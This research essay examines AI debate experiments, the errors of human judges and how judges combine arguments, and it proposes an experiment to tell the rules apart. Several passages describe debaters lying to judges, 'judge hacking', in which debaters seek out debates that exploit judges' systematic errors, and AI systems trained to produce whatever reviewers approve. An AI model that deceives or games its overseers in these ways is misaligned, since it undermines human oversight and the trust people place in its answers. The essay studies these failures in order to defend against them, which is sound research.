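The numbers in the last row are grades, so only their pattern matters. A judge who follows a presumption ignores the weaker inspector. With the better inspector, she ends at the same grade wherever she started. A biased judge moves gradually, but by a different factor in each direction. The experiment would need a second version on a subject people care about, because few have a reason to resist learning that a bridge was rusty.

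## Whether the AI debate experiments favour either account

Researchers ran the debate experiments to measure how often human judges pick the right answer, not to study how they weigh arguments. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fits both plausible reasoning and a probabilistic model to people's judgments of AI debates. But two of the earlier experiments recorded judges' confidence and reasons as well as their verdicts, and these records might favour one account.

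### Debates about stories the judge could not read

The first attempts had little success. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues let judges skim a story for 90 seconds and then read one or two turns of debate about it. The debate did not make the judges' answers significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters. Their own judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

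Michael and colleagues took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and all readers got right with unlimited time. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each turn had at most 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and an average debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The human debaters stood in for future AI systems. In a second set of sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced them.

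Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question, but with only language models as debaters. In the main test with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one it predicted a judge would find most persuasive. Each session had three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater or 300 for a consultant. The 21 judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions.

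| Who argued | Judges right in debate | Judges right in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 lied poorly, which explains part of the middle row. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Human consultants lied better, fooling the judge 40 per cent of the time when they defended the wrong answer. GPT-4 also repeated itself, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. Khan and colleagues' result was more stable. Across several trial runs with different prompts and word limits, judges were right in 86 to 92 per cent of debates. They were less accurate when two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, debated. All of these models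 are now old, so the figures don't show how well people judge debates between current systems.

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, so most of the above-chance accuracy of judges who saw debates came from the debates. This baseline matters because people's own knowledge can make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments that had seemed to support simple methods and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not.

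Verified quotations made the judges' task easier, but they also make it harder to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose an argument has two linked premises, a quotation that the judge knows is genuine and an interpretation that she believes to degree 0.7. Taking the weakest premise gives 0.7, and multiplying the premises gives 1 × 0.7, also 0.7. The two rules give different answers only if at least two premises are doubtful. In a survey that 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges answered, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations, so many of their verdicts may have come from arguments on which the two rules agree.

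### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the transcripts that had led to wrong verdicts and labelled each with one or more causes. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each label:

| Cause | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
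| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Judge made an invalid inference | – | 2% | – | 4% |

Most of these errors involve evidence that the judge never saw or overlooked. In a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the other debater had no chance to reply. A judge who stops this early will make mistakes however she combines premises.

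The low figures for invalid inference don't show that judges combined premises correctly. Someone who reads a lost debate can easily see that the honest debater missed a better quotation, but can't easily see that the judge rated a linked argument by its weakest premise. The researchers also examined only wrong verdicts, so they would have missed cases where a judge used a bad rule and still reached the right verdict.

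Judges' reactions to lies are a little more informative. Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater should lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one argument. Because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, Michael and colleagues did not impose this rule and asked judges only to find the right answer. Judges still usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. If they had followed the strongest-argument rule and rated each argument separately, the lie would have defeated only the argument that contained it. A probabilistic judge would trust the liar less in general, and so give less weight to everything the liar said without a verified quotation. But Walton's critical question about trustworthiness has the same effect if the judge applies it to the debater as well as to the people the debater cites.

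### What each study recorded

| Type of data | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | When it could separate the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | If the accounts pick different winners |
| Final confidence | A probability for each answer | From 5 to 95 per cent | If researchers analyse linked and convergent arguments separately |
| Changes between rounds | A new probability every round | None in static debates, where judges answered once, at the end | If each round adds one argument of known strength |
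| Ratings of single claims | None, only ratings of each debater | None reported | If judges give them before the verdict |
| Written reasons | Comments every round and a survey | An explanation of the verdict | If judges describe how they combined the arguments |

The most useful data, ratings of single claims, are missing. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how compelling each debater's evidence was and how sound their own reasoning had been, but judges gave these ratings after learning the correct answer. A judge who has just found out that debater A was right will probably think better of A's evidence, so her ratings can't show what she thought of it when she decided. Judges also rated each debater's evidence only as a whole, but testing the weakest-premise rule requires a rating for every premise.

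### Calibrated confidence

A judge is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy. For example, she should be right in 70 per cent of the debates in which she is 70 per cent confident. Michael and colleagues grouped final judgments into confidence bands of ten percentage points and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 11 percentage points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies. In human debates, judges tended to be too cautious when their confidence was below 90 per cent, but those who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time.

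Khan and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they tended to be underconfident. The confidence scale may have contributed to this, since a judge who was 99 per cent sure could report only 95 per cent. When judges in static debates were at least 75 per cent confident, as they were on 65 per cent of the questions, 94 per cent of their answers were right.

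A judge can be well calibrated without doing any probabilistic reasoning, although good calibration is also what we would expect from people who handle probabilities well. Suppose a judge rates each linked argument by its weakest premise, using five grades. After many debates she notices that a side one grade ahead has been right three times in four, so she starts to report 75 per cent in such cases. She is now well calibrated, although she has never multiplied two probabilities. Michael and colleagues' judges had the chance to learn this way, because they found out the right answer after every debate. The page where they entered their probabilities also showed what they would score if each answer were correct. Conversely, a judge may combine premises exactly as probability theory requires and still be badly calibrated because she overestimates the probability of each premise.

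Pooling different kinds of argument can also hide the errors that would reveal a judge's rule. Suppose a judge follows the weakest-premise and strongest-argument rules and reports the resulting value as a probability. Half of her debates turn on two independent witnesses who are each right 75 per cent of the time and who agree. The other half turn on a linked argument with two independent premises, each with a probability of 0.75, whose conclusion is false if either premise is:

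| Argument | Confidence she reports | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses who agree | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Two linked premises | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Both kinds pooled | 0.75 | 0.73 |

She looks almost perfectly calibrated overall, although she is far too cautious about the witnesses and far too confident about the linked premises. A judge who follows probability theory and estimates the premises correctly would be calibrated in both rows. Researchers could therefore test the accounts by measuring calibration separately for each kind of argument, but neither team reported doing so. The underconfidence both teams found in debates doesn't show which rule judges follow either. It could come from judges counting only the best of several good arguments, from averaging them, or from the conservatism that Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal used to explain low ratings of agreeing witnesses.

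### Changes of mind and written reasons

Michael and colleagues' judges gave a new probability after every round, so a reader can follow how their opinions changed. One debate they published is about a Russian agent called Pashkov who sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly says that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and debater B says that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Dividing the judge's odds after each round by her odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that a Bayesian judge would have needed to make the same change:

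| Stage | Judge's belief in A's answer | Implied likelihood ratio | Reason the judge wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.50 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | A's evidence does not mention arms |
| After round 2 | 0.60 | 3.5 | Both sides did mention arms, so the earlier objection was a mistake |
| After round 3 | 0.99 | 66 | A's evidence comes later in the story, and B has not contested it |

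The Bayesian account fits these numbers, but it would fit any others too, because nobody asked the judge how likely B would have been to contest the evidence if B had been right. Plausible reasoning also fits, since the judge raised an objection that suspended A's argument, withdrew the objection, and finally accepted A's conclusion because B had not answered the case for it. The jump from 0.60 to 0.99 could mean that the judge adopted a presumption at that point, but B's silence could also be strong evidence if B could easily have replied.

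Judges' comments are more useful for finding out which arguments they noticed than how they combined them, because people rarely describe how they did this and may not know. A judge who writes that she chose A because B never answered the evidence about the invoice could have ignored every other argument, or she could have counted them all and mentioned only the most important one. Khan and colleagues also selected their judges partly for the quality of their explanations, and people who explain themselves well may weigh arguments differently from others.

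The changes between rounds allow one test of whether a judge's probabilities are coherent. A probabilistic judge's expected belief after the next round must equal her current belief. If she is at 0.7, she might have an even chance of rising to 0.9 or falling to 0.5, which average 0.7. If judges who say 0.7 rise to an average of 0.8 a round later, they have been too cautious. This would be evidence that their probabilities do not match the facts, but not that they use Rescher's rules.

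Michael and colleagues released their transcripts, so other researchers could also ask new readers to rate each claim and mark which premises depend on each other. They could then check which account better predicts how the original judges changed their minds. This would be cheaper than a new experiment, but the new readers might rate the claims differently from the original judges, and in many debates the two accounts would predict nearly the same change.

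### Models of the judge

Most researchers who model debate judges want to predict or prevent the judges' errors, and for that they don't need to know how judges combine premises. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Asking more people and taking the majority answer removes random error but worsens any error that most people share, as with the panels of judges.

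This model assumes nothing about how people weigh arguments. In the simplest version, as in prover-estimator debate, a person answers only small questions and a fixed procedure combines the answers. Irving, commenting on the same problem, imagines doing the whole computation instead of letting debaters choose a branch. Even that full computation can give unsafe answers if people are systematically biased, so training the debaters perfectly would not solve the problem.

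UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, names several possible sources of systematic error, including unusual prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning. It suggests giving more weight to confident answers, which assumes that they are more likely to be correct. Khan and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges' answers, and majorities weighted by confidence did best, raising accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Taking the most confident judge's answer, which resembles the strongest-source rule, helped less. This is some evidence that less confident answers contain useful information that a strongest-source rule discards. But the researchers combined the answers themselves, so the result doesn't show how a person combines arguments.

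Judge hacking makes judges' systematic errors more dangerous, because debaters can look for the debates in which judges make them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems that do safety research are trained to produce whatever reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. The blog version adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Judges might have to combine it using an intuitive rule, and neither taking the minimum nor multiplying works well for this.

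According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) makes the case for diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking. Suppose a debater has found a debate in which anyone who follows the weakest-premise rule picks the wrong answer and everyone else picks the right one:

| People who follow the rule | One judge is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
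| 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% |

A jury's usefulness against this attack depends on whether only a minority of judges follow the rule, and nobody has measured that in AI debates.

Other projects study judges' errors directly. Esther Liu's *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* assumes that verdicts can depend on presentation as well as on the quality of the arguments. Her experiments give the same advantage to one side of a debate and then to the other, and compare the results. If a side wins 65 per cent of the time with a more confident style and 45 per cent when its opponent has that style, the average of 55 per cent reflects its case, and the style adds 10 points for whichever side uses it. Liu planned a first version of the project, with a dataset and a model of judges' decisions, for September 2026. The method does not assume any rule for combining arguments, but it could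 help test one. An experimenter could give a long linked argument first to one side and then to the other to see whether length alone loses votes.

One could also train or instruct a language model to imitate a judge. Rahman and colleagues gave language models human-like personas and had them judge the same kind of debates as people. The best of these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. A faithful model of people would make the same mistakes they do, so these judges were too accurate to qualify. Even a model as accurate as a person might make different mistakes. Two judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree in only 58 per cent of debates with two answers. Khan and colleagues found signs that people and models differ in what persuades them. Their AI judges rated Claude 2.1 as a much stronger debater than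 GPT-3.5, but human judges gave very similar results with both.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, so that their feedback can be interpreted correctly in training even when they misunderstand that behaviour. They suggest using large AI models' internal representations to mimic those beliefs. They assume that a model can represent a judge's beliefs well enough to correct for them, but such a model could predict her verdicts without showing whether she takes minimums or multiplies.

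Ratings of single claims would give these models more to work with. An experimenter could analyse them with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36, and one who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. d′ measures how well a judge assesses the premises but not how she combines them. Two judges could rate every premise identically and still choose different winners, and those are the cases that matter for comparing the two accounts.

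### An experiment that would separate the accounts

An experimenter would first have to find out how strong each judge thinks the premises are, then show her debates in which the accounts favour different sides. The comparison should include a third rule, averaging, because it predicted ratings about as well as the unadjusted Bayesian account in Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal's corroboration conditions. Four kinds of debate would be enough to give each rule its own pattern of winners:

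| Debate | A's case | B's case | Weakest premise and strongest argument | Probability | Averaging each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal premises | Two linked premises: 0.6 and 0.6 | One premise: 0.5 | A (0.6 to 0.5) | B (0.36 to 0.5) | A (0.6 to 0.5) |
| Unequal premises | Two linked premises: 0.9 and 0.4 | One premise: 0.5 | B (0.4 to 0.5) | B (0.36 to 0.5) | A (0.65 to 0.5) |
| Equal witnesses | Two witnesses: 0.7 and 0.7 | One witness: 0.8 | B (0.7 to 0.8) | A (5.44 to 4) | B (0.7 to 0.8) |
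| Unequal witnesses | Two witnesses: 0.8 and 0.6 | One witness: 0.75 | A (0.8 to 0.75) | A (6 to 3) | B (0.7 to 0.75) |

For the witnesses, the numbers are how often each one is right, and the probability column compares the two sides' likelihood ratios, starting from even odds. For the premises, the column compares the chances that each side's argument is sound, as in the bridge debate.

A judge might instead average everything on one scale, counting B's witness at 0.8 as 0.2 for A. She would choose A in all four debates. So would a judge who only counts claims, since A always has more. The two judges would choose differently in a fifth debate where A has two witnesses at 0.55 and B has one at 0.9. The average for A would be 0.4, so only the judge who counts claims would still choose A.

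Before the debate, judges would see each claim separately, with its evidence but without knowing which side it supports, and estimate the chance that it is true. For linked arguments, they would also estimate the chance of the second premise assuming the first is true. Without that estimate, a judge who thinks the two premises are either both true or both false would appear to be taking the minimum. The experimenter would then calculate each rule's predictions from the judge's own ratings, which will often differ from the values the debate's designer intended. At least two premises in each linked argument should be doubtful, so verified quotations would have to be rare.

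Rating the premises might change how people judge by encouraging them to calculate, so a second group could judge the same debates without rating anything first. The experimenter could predict this group's verdicts from the first group's average ratings. If the two groups choose the same winners, the ratings probably made little difference. After the verdict, judges in both groups would rate the strength of each side's case on separate scales, so that someone who finds both cases highly plausible can report it.

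Each judge would also need to see several debates of each kind. If half of the judges multiply and the other half go by the weakest premise, the group will split evenly on the debates with equal premises, as it would if everyone guessed. Suppose a judge follows her rule 80 per cent of the time and chooses the other side the rest of the time. In twelve such debates, she will choose A an average of 2.4 times if she multiplies and 9.6 times if she goes by the weakest premise. If she multiplies, she has only about a 2 per cent chance of choosing A six or more times. Easy debates, in which every rule gives the same winner, would show how often judges make mistakes for other reasons.

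A fair comparison would give each rule a single adjustable number, for how consistently a judge chooses the side the rule favours. The experimenter would set that number using half of the debates and see which rule best predicts verdicts in the rest. The sides should also swap arguments, as in Liu's project, and have the same number of words, so that judges' preferences for a style or for long speeches aren't mistaken for a rule for weighing evidence.

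Scripted debates of this kind are much tidier than real ones. In a second stage, AI debaters could argue freely about documents the judge cannot see, and the judge could rate the main claims before giving a verdict. The experimenter could then train the debaters on the verdicts of different groups of judges. Debaters trained on judges who go by the weakest premise should use a larger number of doubtful premises than debaters trained on judges who multiply the premises' probabilities. Such a difference would be further evidence of how the judges weigh arguments, provided both groups have the same word limits.
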